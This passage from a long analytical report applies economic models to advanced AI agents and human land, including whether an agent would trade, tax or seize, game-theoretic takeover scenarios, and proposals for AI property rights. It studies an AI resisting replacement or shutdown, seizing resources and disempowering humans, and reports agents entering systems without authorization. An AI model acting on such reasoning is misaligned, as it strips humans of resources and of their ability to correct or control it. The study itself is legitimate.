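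This would help people without land with many purchases, since a wage that had fallen by a fifth would still buy plenty of computers and clothes. But measured in land, the wage would have fallen a hundredfold, just as before. If a worker had been spending 5% of his wage on the land that fed and housed him, renting the same land would now cost five times his whole wage. To survive, he would need somebody to produce food and shelter with far less land, perhaps in stacked greenhouses, which need a great deal of energy. In his research summary for NBER, Korinek likewise expects that computers and robots may become cheaper relative to other things while energy, food and housing become more expensive.

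Wages also depend on how well machines can replace people. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their use of machines relative to workers when the relative cost of machines falls by 1%. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, if production needs a resource in fixed supply and technology improves only the machines, wages rise in the long run only if this elasticity is less than 1 divided by the resource's share of output. The cut-off is 20 when the resource's share is 5%, and 2 when it is one half. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages go to zero in both cases. Without the fixed resource, wages under perfect substitution would stagnate.

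Trammell and Korinek consider it unlikely that a hard limit on resources will constrain output in the foreseeable future, partly because humanity uses so little energy compared with the sunlight that reaches the ground. But their growth formula implies that this gap could close within decades if energy use kept pace with output. If resource owners receive 5% of income, as they do today, full automation lets output grow twenty times as fast as technology improves, so an improvement of 1% a year would give growth of 20%. Trammell and Korinek accept that resources may eventually hold output back much more. If machines cannot easily replace a resource in production, the share of income going to its owners climbs towards 100%. Today's 5% is therefore a poor guide to the late stages of such growth, when the risk of humans being outbid for land and energy is greatest.

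*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a more hopeful picture of income from work. In its model, machines gradually take over tasks until almost none are left that only humans can do. Total wages can still hold up if the remaining workers become more productive fast enough, or if the economy accumulates enough capital for them to work with. But the production function contains only capital and labour, both of which can grow. A fixed supply of land would not protect wages the way growing capital could.

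Another objection is that cheap automation need not raise rents. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), people divide their spending among an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. Total rent is (β/γ)(*M* − *qX*), where *M* is the economy's stock of other resources, *qX* is what people spend on the automated good, and β and γ measure how much they value land and everything else, respectively. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, they spend more on it and have less to bid on land, so rent falls.

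The formula follows from the budget in a few lines, so it is easy to check. This matters because Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations and says that a human must still check all the proofs. Applying the formula to AI agents is less straightforward, because making the automated good requires no land in Song's model, whereas a data centre in the valley needs ground, cooling water and power. Agents that bought three times as much computing would need more land, unless the technology saved land as quickly as demand grew.

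None of this has shown up in the statistics so far. In 2018 Korinek suggested that rising land prices in Silicon Valley and labour's falling share of income were consistent with the rise of artificial agents. In a later review, he and Trammell find that capital and labour still complement each other, and that other forces can easily explain the small increase in capital's share. In the models, wages fall only once machines can replace people almost completely, so the absence of a trend now is weak evidence either way.

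### When the owners are human

Humans now own nearly all the world's land, privately or through their governments. If they kept it and agents honoured their titles, humans as a group would become very rich. In the last row of the table, an owner of one unit of land receives 5 a year, enough to feed 25 people. The owner might spend 1 of that on human musicians or teachers, which would support five of them at subsistence.

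Governments could also tax rent and distribute the revenue. Korinek and Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that, under plausible conditions, a tax can compensate people who lose from automation without distorting the economy. A tax on land rent is the standard example, because it doesn't reduce the amount of land. If there were one human for every unit of land in the worked example, a 3% tax on rent would raise 0.15 per head, just enough to raise everyone's income from the wage of 0.05 to subsistence. Owners could easily bear such a small tax, but somebody would need the power to collect it, including on any land that AI agents had bought.

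In Song's model, the share of land a group uses is a weighted average of its share of land ownership and its share of all other purchasing power. The weights depend on how much people value land compared with other goods. If the weights are equal, humans who owned 10% of the land and had almost no other income would use about 5% of all land. They would rent out the rest of their land to pay for other goods. Owning land therefore gives a group some protection even after its labour has become worthless, though a few families might own the whole 10%.

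Human owners might also sell. Korinek notes that AI agents could accumulate resources within the rules of property because they are more productive or more patient. Patience is measured by the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an owner gives to a payoff one year later. To an owner with discount factor δ, a plot that earns rent *R* every year from next year on is worth δ*R*/(1 − δ). A farmer with a discount factor of 0.95 values the plot at 19 years' rent. An AI agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values it at 99 years' rent, and can outbid the farmer even if it has no better use for the land.

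The problem is worse if people sell their land before they expect its rent to rise. A farmer who sold 0.04 units of land while it still earned 0.02 a year would accept 0.38 if he expected no change. Once machines had driven his wage down to 0.05, that sum would cover the gap between his wage and subsistence for about two and a half years, whereas the land would have supported him indefinitely. If he and the buyers had foreseen the rise in rent, he would have asked for much more and they would have competed to pay it, so informed sellers need not lose. But each sale is permanent, and the seller's children have no claim on the rent. The fishing and irrigation groups that Ostrom described were safe from this because they could not sell their rights.

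## When a stronger agent trades, taxes or seizes

So far, AI agents have paid for the land and power they used. A strong enough agent could take them without paying, and one that gave no weight to humans would have no scruples about doing so. But conquerors have often taxed villages instead of burning them, because a burnt village pays nothing the next year. An agent might likewise spare people so that it could keep taxing them.

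In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) works out when a stronger agent would trade, tax or seize. He imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips, cares nothing for humans and needs zinc, which humans own. He works through four cases, each of which leaves humans in a weaker position than the one before. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), welcomed an earlier version of the paper as a serious formal model, though not as the final word.

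### Punishment and flight

In the first case, the agent can buy the zinc or steal it, and human governments can still punish theft. They can take the zinc back and fine the agent, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. They will do this only if they would lose less by punishing the agent than they lose from the theft. An agent that expects punishment buys the zinc, because being punished would leave it worse off than paying. If governments would lose more by punishing the agent, it steals the zinc and they don't punish it.

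Thompson compares the unpunished thefts to the crime that societies tolerate because perfect policing would be too expensive. In the valley, an agent could take $50 worth of water from each of 4,000 farms, or $200,000 in total, and if a lawsuit cost $5,000, no farmer would sue alone. The farmers would need some way to sue as a group.

In the second case, no government can punish the agent. Several equally strong agents each control a territory, and humans can move some of their zinc production from one territory to another. The local agent can seize everything or "skim", which means taking less so that people stay. If it ever seizes everything, people leave for good. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which agents compete by stealing less. People gain from leaving only if a neighbouring agent takes less, and Thompson assumes that one does, perhaps because it has less use for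 zinc or is more benevolent.

### Why a ruler might tax

In the third case, one agent dominates and the others cannot escape. Thompson borrows the logic of this case from the economist Mancur Olson. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares roving bandits with a bandit who settles down. Roving bandits strip a place and move on, so nobody there has a reason to produce much, and soon there is little left to steal. A bandit who monopolizes theft in one place can do better by taking a regular share as tax. Olson called this ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest, and argued that it also leads him to keep the peace and provide public goods.

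Suppose the agent gets *S* in the year it seizes everything. People who have lost everything have less reason to work, so it gets only *s* in each later year. If it taxes them instead, it gets *T* every year. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + …, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Seizing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

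Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Let *S* be 100, *T* be 40 and *s* be 10. Seizing brings in 60 more than the tax this year, but 30 less in every later year. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the agent taxes if δ is at least 0.67.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing forever | Value of seizing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
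| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | Seizes |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 | Either |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | Taxes |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily. Software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. But a long life isn't enough if the agent might lose control of the valley. Olson observed that a ruler who expects a short reign does best to confiscate any asset worth more now than the taxes it would yield during his reign. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 30% chance each year of losing the valley to a rival should act as if its discount factor were 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, which is low enough that it would seize.

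Rapid growth has a similar effect, which Thompson does not consider. If an agent can double its resources in a year by investing them, a unit of zinc today is worth two units next year, so its effective discount factor for zinc is 0.5, however long it expects to live. At that rate it would seize everything, unless human output were also growing quickly. If its resources took two years to double, the discount factor would be 0.71 and it would tax. The two growth rates Binder considered possible for a fully automated economy therefore lead to opposite results in this example.

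A patient ruler need not be generous. Thompson's tax leaves people just enough to keep them producing. Suppose they would produce 100 units untaxed, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1 unit. A 50% rate then raises the most revenue. Output falls to 50, the agent takes 25, and people keep 25, a quarter of what they had before. Thompson accepts that the same logic could produce slavery, with an owner that feeds, educates and gives medical care to its slaves only as far as this raises their output. He thinks self-interest protects against pointless cruelty, but that is a much weaker assurance than his optimistic conclusion that catastrophe is avoidable might suggest.

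### Payment in advance

In the last case, the agent meets humans only once, so it has no future taxes to protect and steals any zinc they pile up for sale. Thompson proposes that people produce only what they need to survive. This leaves the agent almost nothing to steal, and if it wants more zinc, it has to pay people before they make any. It pays in advance when β*E* ≥ *I*, where *E* is its gain from buying, *I* is what it gets by ignoring humans and looking elsewhere, and β is its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, the agent pays in advance when β is at least 0.8. At a lower β, it ignores the humans, who go on living at subsistence.

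Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007) studies late precolonial west central Africa, where travelling middlemen were strong enough to rob the producers they dealt with. The middlemen paid in advance for goods such as ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Because the producers then owed them these goods, trade was more attractive to the middlemen than plunder. Producers also demanded tribute from the middlemen as compensation for the risk.

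The step from these producers to a superintelligence has two gaps. First, the agent might take its payment back once the zinc had arrived, which Thompson's game does not include. People would be safer if paid in something the agent could not recover, such as food they had already eaten. Second, the agent might force people to work. Refusing to produce is a strong bargaining position only if the other side cannot make refusal worse than working for nothing. In the Congo Free State in the 1890s, King Leopold's agents obtained wild rubber by holding villagers' relatives hostage until the villagers brought in their quotas.

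### What changes when the resource is land or sunlight

All four cases concern zinc that people produce. Thompson doesn't apply his condition to land or sunlight, and the test that follows is this report's own analysis.

A solar panel in the valley produces the same power whether or not the farmers stay, so the agent's takings do not fall after a seizure. This means *s* equals *S*, and the left side of the condition is zero. With *S* at 100 and *T* at 40, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 60, which is false. However patient the agent is, it gets more by driving the farmers out (100 a year) than by taxing them (40 a year).

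Between zinc and sunlight are resources whose yield depends partly on people. Let *h* be the share of the yield that disappears if people stop working, and *k* the share that the agent leaves them. Then *s* = (1 − *h*)*S* and *T* = (1 − *k*)*S*, and Thompson's condition simplifies to

*k* ≤ δ*h*.

The agent will therefore leave people at most the share of a resource's output that depends on them, reduced slightly because the agent discounts the future. In the zinc example, where *h* is 0.9, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would rather leave people up to 86% of the output than seize it all. If machines could do nearly everything on an irrigated farm and only a tenth of the harvest depended on the farmers' knowledge, the limit would be 9.5%. The limit for sunlight is zero because none of it depends on people.

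The other two defences also fail. People who flee can take their seeds and skills, but they leave behind the fields and the river, which are all the agent wanted. Farmers can refuse to plough, but they can't withhold the sunlight from land the agent controls. Blowing up the dam would at least harm the agent, but the farmers live downstream, so the agent might reasonably doubt a threat to do it.

Forests and fisheries differ from sunlight because seizing everything at once destroys the stock. If clear-cutting the valley's forest yields 100 this year and 10 a year afterwards, while careful logging yields 40 every year, a patient agent will log carefully. The numbers are the same as in Thompson's tax example, but here the agent leaves timber standing for its own future logging. That gives it no reason to let villagers cut firewood, so it can conserve the forest for centuries while excluding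 all humans from it.

Humans keep some protection where seizure is expensive. Suppose the agent pays a one-time cost *K* to take the valley, covering weapons, repairs and lost trade. When the yield doesn't depend on people, the agent prefers the tax only if *K* is at least (*S* − *T*)/(1 − δ). With *S* at 100 and *T* at 40, this threshold is 120 for an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, 600 at 0.9 and 6,000 at 0.99. The most patient of these agents would therefore seize the valley unless doing so cost at least 60 years of its full yield.

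Thompson's lesson about patience is reversed for land, because a short-sighted agent is less likely to undertake a conquest whose benefits arrive over many decades. Some researchers propose building AI systems that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire by making powerful agents seize instead of tax, which is a sound warning for zinc and other things that people make. Making an agent patient would therefore help protect human workers, but human landowners would often be safer if it were impatient.

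A stronger agent also has less reason to seize a resource that depends on human upkeep or knowledge. Terraced fields wash away if nobody repairs the walls, and an old irrigation system may work only because a few families know when to open each gate. The middlemen who traded ivory and wild rubber needed people to hunt the elephants and tap the plants. Nearly every resource still depends on people in this way, since machines can't run a mine or a farm without them. Thompson expects people to remain useful because of comparative advantage, but machines that could do their work for less than it costs to feed them would end this dependence. An agent that expected to have such machines in five years might tax people until then and seize the land afterwards.

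Thompson briefly considers an agent that needs nothing from humans. He argues that it would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to reduce any pollution it caused. The first claim is true of an agent that has no use for anything humans hold, but an agent can manage without human labour and still want human land. That combination is the most dangerous one for the valley. It is also hard to see what people would pay with. Thompson argues that greater damage gives humanity a stronger reason to find the money, but that does not give people anything the agent wants.

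Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the agent, they cannot leave, and the agent is impatient. For land and sunlight, however, humans' inability to punish the agent is enough once machines can replace human work and conquest takes few resources.

### Agents that cannot trust their helpers

An agent might also hold back because building the means of conquest could endanger it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2018), begins with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources will take everything. But Gans assumes that a new AI lacks this power and has to use resources to gain it.

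Suppose an AI faces 100 people, ranked from weakest to strongest, who each own one unit of resources. If becoming stronger than the next person always uses half a unit, the AI gains half a unit each time and continues until it has taken everything. If overtaking person number *n* takes *n*/50 units, the AI breaks even at the fiftieth person and leaves the stronger half alone. These made-up numbers illustrate Gans's condition that the AI takes everything if each step in power brings in more resources than it uses. Under these assumptions, a village with no army would lose its land long before a nuclear power did.

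Gans then assumes that an AI can become more powerful only by building separate, specialised AIs with goals of their own. To gain power, a paperclip-making AI would have to switch on another AI whose goal was to accumulate power. The new AI would be stronger than its maker and would take the maker's resources, leaving nothing for paperclips. The maker can foresee this problem, which is the same one humans face with AI, so it never switches the other AI on. It can still safely build research AIs, because they have no power to take anything from it and have the same reason not to build a power-seeking AI.

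*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even if the maker gave its helper the goal of handing over whatever it seized, the helper would still use resources its maker wanted, because it could never be sure that its job was finished. As long as there was some chance that it would be needed again, it would keep itself running and go on gathering power. Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips for the same reason.

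The argument would also give Yudkowsky's lazy agent a reason not to build an energetic one to do its work. How far the argument applies depends on whether agents need separate helpers. Gans concedes that it fails if a single AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, and he leaves open which kind of AI is more likely. Thompson sets the argument aside by assuming a superintelligence strong enough to control any agents it employs. Copying may be a more practical way around the problem, because an agent could build an army of copies that have no conflict of interest with it, as long as they keep its goals.

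Gans also assumes that the paperclip AI starts out powerless. An agent that already ran the valley's dam, power lines and security drones would already have the means to seize resources. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, he says the greater risk is that a human deliberately builds an AI to acquire power and succeeds.

An AI that cannot seize resources and has to trade for them can still make some people worse off. A tenant farmer, for example, can lose the land he rents if his landlord prefers a data centre's offer. Gans concludes that such trade cannot make humans worse off, but that holds only for the people who trade with the AI.

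### What a settlement would leave

If neither side wants a fight, they might agree to divide the resources. Optimists point out that war destroys things both sides value, so there should be a division both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon made this argument about states in 1995, and it doesn't require either side to care about the other.

How much humans keep depends on how much the agent would lose by fighting. Suppose the valley is worth 100, the agent has a 95% chance of winning a war for it, and the fighting itself would lose the agent 3 and humans 20. War then has an expected value of 95 − 3 = 92 for the agent and 5 − 20 = −15 for humans, so both prefer any settlement that leaves humans between 0 and 8 to war. If the agent were certain to win, humans could get at most 3, the amount the agent would lose in the fighting.

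Critics of the optimistic view mostly accept this reasoning but dispute how reassuring it is. Humans now hold nearly all the land, and farming alone uses about a third of it. A settlement at 8% would be far better than losing a war but far worse than the present. The optimists' case for building such agents anyway depends on growth. If the economy became twenty times larger, 8% of its output would be 1.6 times everything humans produce today, and people could be richer on average than today. But the amount of land would not grow, and 8% of it is less than a quarter of what farming uses now. People could be better off under such a settlement only if they could produce food on much less land or buy it from someone who did.

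Humans and the agent might also fail to reach a settlement, or the settlement might not last. Fearon gave three reasons why rational states still go to war: they misjudge each other's strength, they cannot divide what they are fighting over, or they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Land and water are easy enough to divide, and an agent could show humans how strong it was, although a demonstration might do damage or give away an advantage. Trust is the harder problem, because the agent's power would probably grow after the agreement. If its chance of winning rose to 99% and the cost of war fell to 1, the most humans could keep would drop from 8 to 2, and the agent would have a reason to reopen the deal.

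Rulers have sometimes solved this problem by limiting their own power. Thompson suggests that a superintelligence might do the same, for example by fixing its tax rates or promising a fair procedure before it takes anything. People who trusted the limit would invest and produce more, so the agent would collect more tax in the long run. This incentive does not apply to sunlight, because the supply does not increase when people feel secure. For land and sunlight, someone else would have to enforce the settlement. If no human government could, other AI agents would have to do it, perhaps under a legal system that gave them rights, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes.

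## Whether property rules among AI agents would protect human holdings

AI agents might have their own reasons to enforce property rights over land. An agent that runs data centres needs some assurance that its neighbours won't take its chips and power lines, so a world of many agents would probably have some form of property law. If that law covered human owners too, a farmer might keep his field even if no agent cared about his welfare.

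### The case for a shared law

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that sharing laws with robots would matter more than sharing values with them. If robots get what they want mainly by trading, he wrote, "you shouldn't much care what exactly they want". He compared planning for a future in which robots far surpass people to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they look for a country whose people respect their property. If robots kept the peace with humans using the same law they used among themselves, Hanson expected human savings to pay for a comfortable life on the margins of a very rich world.

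Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, applies similar reasoning to misaligned agents. If a paperclip-making agent of roughly human ability steals, people may switch it off, and then it makes no paperclips. It does better by owning a business and buying its wire. Even if this works, Barnett expects humans to lose much of their share of wealth and power. He compares them to the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, many of whom stayed rich while their class lost its dominance. The comparison fits Britain better than Russia, where the new government confiscated the nobles' estates after 1917.

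Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Many AI agents with different goals will share the economy, and each will need its property to be safe from the others.
2. A rule that protects every owner is cheaper and safer than a rule with exceptions, because agents would have to define each exception and stop others from stretching it.
3. If strong agents took human property, weaker agents would conclude that they might be next, and would arm themselves or invest less.
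4. The agents will therefore respect human titles along with their own.

Denying humans property rights could also harm AI agents, because one title often depends on another. An AI-run company owns a field in the valley because it bought the land from a farmer, and if farmers' titles were worthless, a rival could dispute the company's title too. Humans might also own shares in AI-run companies or lend them money. Agents that wanted to confiscate everything humans owned would have to rework many of their own accounts.

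Hanson's comparison leaves out much of what protects retired people, though. Workers could vote to take retired people's savings, but they expect to grow old themselves, many care about their parents, and retired people vote too. AI agents that give humans no weight would have no such ties to them, and might not let them vote.

Even a law that applied equally to everyone could ruin the farmer. In the earlier example with the cheapest machines, he had 0.04 units of land, earned 0.05 in wages and 0.2 in rent, and needed 0.2 to survive. A land tax of more than 25% of rent would starve him, even though he kept his title and every AI landowner paid the same rate. The agents could spend the revenue on power lines and launch sites that they used and he did not.

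### A law that leaves humans out

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument that property rules among AI agents would protect human holdings. They doubt that a society of AI agents will form, because one AI might get far enough ahead to control everything, or several might merge or build a joint successor. If such a society does form, they expect its members to respect one another's property but not anyone else's, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief.

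AI agents might also have ways of trusting one another that humans cannot use. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that agents could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to make inspection easier, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans could not safely join a deal made this way, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require humans to obey the mice's decisions. Nobody could say when this arrangement would end or what would replace it, but they expect the mice would soon hold little or no real power. They expect the same for humans in a world where humans own most things but superintelligent agents could easily take them.

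Property systems work even though they ignore hens and mice. This is weaker evidence that a system could still work after taking titles away from existing owners, because hens and mice never held titles. Humans already hold them, under the same courts and land registries that AI agents would start out using.

A closer case is *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), in which the US Supreme Court considered two claims to land in what is now Illinois. One claim rested on purchases from Native American tribes in the 1770s, the other on a later grant from the federal government. The court upheld the grant, ruling that tribes had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. This exception to ordinary property rights harmed some members of the society that made it, because people who had bought directly from tribes lost their claims. But it did not undermine other settlers' titles,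 and may have made them more secure by tracing them all to one source. The legal system lasted for generations with this large exception in it, which counts against the second step of the shared-rules argument.

### How American settlers went from buying land to fighting for it

However, Americans bought land from tribes in some periods and fought for it in others, rather than simply taking it from the start. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why, using a model from the economics of legal disputes. Settlers arrived with royal charters to land that tribes could credibly claim to control. According to Truth on the Market's summary of the article, each side then had to press its claim or abandon it. As in Fearon's argument about states, the two sides should usually reach an agreement, unless whoever decides to start a fight would lose little by it.

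Their evidence includes counts of treaties and battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties in the next three. According to the Independent Institute, payments for tribal land had reached about $800 million by the twentieth century.

Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the growth of a standing army. Before then, settlers who wanted tribal land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate. With a standing army, taxpayers elsewhere paid for most of the fighting.

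A hypothetical example shows how this could end negotiations. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers, who have a 90% chance of winning a war that would cost their side 30. If they bear the whole cost, war is worth 90 − 30 = 60 to them, and they would pay up to 40 to avoid it. If taxpayers bear 27 of the 30, war is worth 87 to the settlers, and they would pay no more than 13. Now suppose waiting for a treaty costs the settlers 15. If they bear the whole cost of war, they can still offer the tribe up to 25. If taxpayers bear 27, the settlers would rather fight, because even a treaty that gave them the land for nothing would be worth only 85 to them.

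The counts fit this explanation but do not prove it. In the same decades, settlers reached the Great Plains, prospectors found gold in the West and companies began to build railways across it, all of which made tribal land more valuable. Accounts of the timing also differ. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while Anderson, according to a book review from the Independent Institute, attributes the wars after the Civil War to a standing army that needed someone to fight. The United States had also used regular soldiers against tribes as early as the 1790s, though far fewer.

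Counting treaties also makes the early period look more peaceful than it was. In the Treaty of New Echota (1835), the United States promised $5 million for the Cherokee homeland. A small faction signed it against the wishes of most Cherokees, soldiers later forced the nation west, and thousands died. In *The elasticity of force*, a Montana State University thesis on the terms of these treaties, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for land. When a stronger party buys land, the price depends partly on what it could take by force. A farmer in the valley who sold his field to an AI agent at the "market price" might be in a similar position.

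Property rules among AI agents could make human property less safe. To protect their property from one another, the agents would have to maintain courts and some armed force. Once that force existed, an agent that wanted a valley farmed by humans could use it against the farmers at little extra cost, much as settlers used an army that others paid for.

### Which agents could be next

The argument that shared property rules would protect human holdings depends on whether AI agents would expect to end up in the same position as humans. Workers leave pensions alone partly because almost all of them expect to grow old. Settlers who took tribal land had no such reason for restraint, because they did not have to fear becoming Native American.

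An AI agent won't become human, so a law protecting only AI agents would not directly threaten any of them. The line between humans and AIs is also clearer than most lines between one AI and another. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models to speed up an internet connection. When the swarm uses a defence contractor's network without permission, investigators cannot tell which AI was responsible or even how many there were. A society of such agents would find it much harder to decide which of them owned what than to tell humans from AIs.

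But the agents might take human land for a reason that also applied to some of them, such as the owners being weak and producing little. An AI system can soon fit that description, since developers now release stronger ones every few months. An agent that expected to be outclassed next year would want a rule that weak owners keep what they have. It would want this rule less if it could upgrade itself or pass its goals to a successor. If the ranking among agents were already fixed, the strongest could take human land without fearing that they would later lose their own for the same reason, and the weaker ones could not stop them.

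None of these writers works out how much risk would deter the agents, but a simple case gives an idea. Suppose that humans own a share *h* of everything, and the agents could seize it for free and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every agent's holdings would then be 1/(1 − *h*) times as large as before. Suppose also that the precedent adds a probability *q* that an agent later loses everything. Its expected holdings are (1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) times what it started with, so it gains from the seizure only if

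*q* < *h*.

If humans owned 1% of everything, a 2% risk of later losing everything themselves would be enough to deter agents from seizing that share. If humans owned 90%, the agents would gain on average from a seizure even with an 85% risk of later losing everything. Cautious agents would accept less risk, and resistance would make a seizure less attractive. Still, fear of setting a precedent protects a small human share much better than a large one, and humans now own nearly all the land. Hanson's retired humans would be safer in this respect, because their savings would be a tiny part of a vast economy.

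Mind-reading of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe would reduce *q*. If each agent could verify that the others would never rob an AI, it could take the valley without worrying about its own property. However, the agents would have to verify what the others would want after years of growth and redesign, which is harder than checking what they want today.

Current AI systems provide little evidence about whether property rules among agents would protect human holdings. In 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without authorization, so they do not reliably respect a boundary when crossing it helps with a task. But these agents owned nothing, so they had no property that a bad precedent could put at risk. The incidents also cannot show whether an agent would treat a human's property differently from another agent's.

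### Giving AI agents rights while humans can enforce them

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that humans act before AI agents write the law, by letting them own property, make contracts and sue for damage, as corporations already can. Their argument is based on human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap only 40% with the company's, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%. A capable AI will try to prevent its replacement, and because governments would side with the company, the AI has a reason to disempower humans in general. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs, in which humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control,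 and the AI can attack by permanently disempowering humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

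Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted. In one version of the game, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to fighting, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But suppose attacking a peaceful opponent yields only 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans must then give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it from attacking, which leaves them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, so the bargain fails. Even if it didn't, the AI would have reason to expect humans to withdraw a right that reduces their payoff so much.

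Trade is more promising because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade that courts enforce, and the two can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. A court can easily enforce the sale of one vaccine, but a treaty against war would not work as a contract because a successful attack might leave no court to hear the case. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue for damage stops people from getting better terms by threatening to wreck the AI.

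Salib and Goldstein also cite studies of people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These are good reasons to think trade can reduce conflict, but neither study involved a group that could do all of the other group's work.

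Trade does not guarantee peace even in the model, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights before AI agents become dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

The count of 1,667 trades gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only for very patient players. With a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. Daily trades would require a yearly discount factor of at least about 0.80, which a moderately patient agent would have. Monthly trades would require about 0.993. An agent that could double its resources every year would fall below both thresholds unless its gains from trade also grew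 quickly.

The result also depends on how powerful the AIs are relative to humans. Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AIs of "moderate power", which might defeat humanity but would run a serious risk in trying. Humans can control weaker systems without granting them rights. If the first candidates for rights are strong enough to win with little loss, they write, "We are dead either way." They think the range of moderate power is wide, partly because humans could make victory damaging for the AIs. For example, humans could prepare a system that would cripple advanced chip production if humans were about to lose.

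Peace through trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay valuable to an AI that is short of chips, since people do not need advanced chips to live. The AI could hire humans to maintain its servers and save its computing time for what it values most. But if the AI is short of energy, which humans also need, it would gain more by taking the power stations and letting people starve. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors, but this would not relieve a shortage of land.

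Humans could also sell their land and water to the AI, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would keep the peace only until the resources were sold. After that, humans would be safe only if their work was still worth buying. A farmer could rent out his field instead of selling it, but an agent strong enough to take sunlit land would gain more by seizing it than by paying rent, as in the earlier test of Thompson's model.

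Even if AI property rights prevent a war, they therefore have a drawback for the valley, because agents that can own land can outbid farmers for it, as in the earlier examples of tenants and sellers. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and would deny them any right to reproduce freely. These limits are meant to stop AIs from becoming too strong to need peace, but an agent could obey all of them and still buy up the river.

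Arbel and colleagues, who include Salib and Goldstein, have since proposed a more limited form of ownership. AI agents would run "algorithmic corporations" that could hold property and make contracts, but identifiable humans would have to own each one. An agent would need the corporation's digital certificate to sell its assets or sign for it, so a court could tell which corporation had acted. If such a corporation bought the dam, its human shareholders would own it indirectly and could claim the profits. The farmers downstream would benefit only if they held shares, and even shareholders would depend on a court that could make the AI managers pay.

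## What it would cost AI agents to spare humans a share

An agent that could take everything without fear of punishment might still leave humans a share, because the share would be so small compared with what it kept. People who hope for this usually cite the resources in space. The Sun gives off far more energy than Earth receives, and there are many other stars.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

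Suppose AI agents build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of orbiting collectors dense enough to catch all of the Sun's light. To keep the valley's crops alive, they would have to let some of that light through. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, catches only what falls on a disc with an area of π*r*². Its share is therefore

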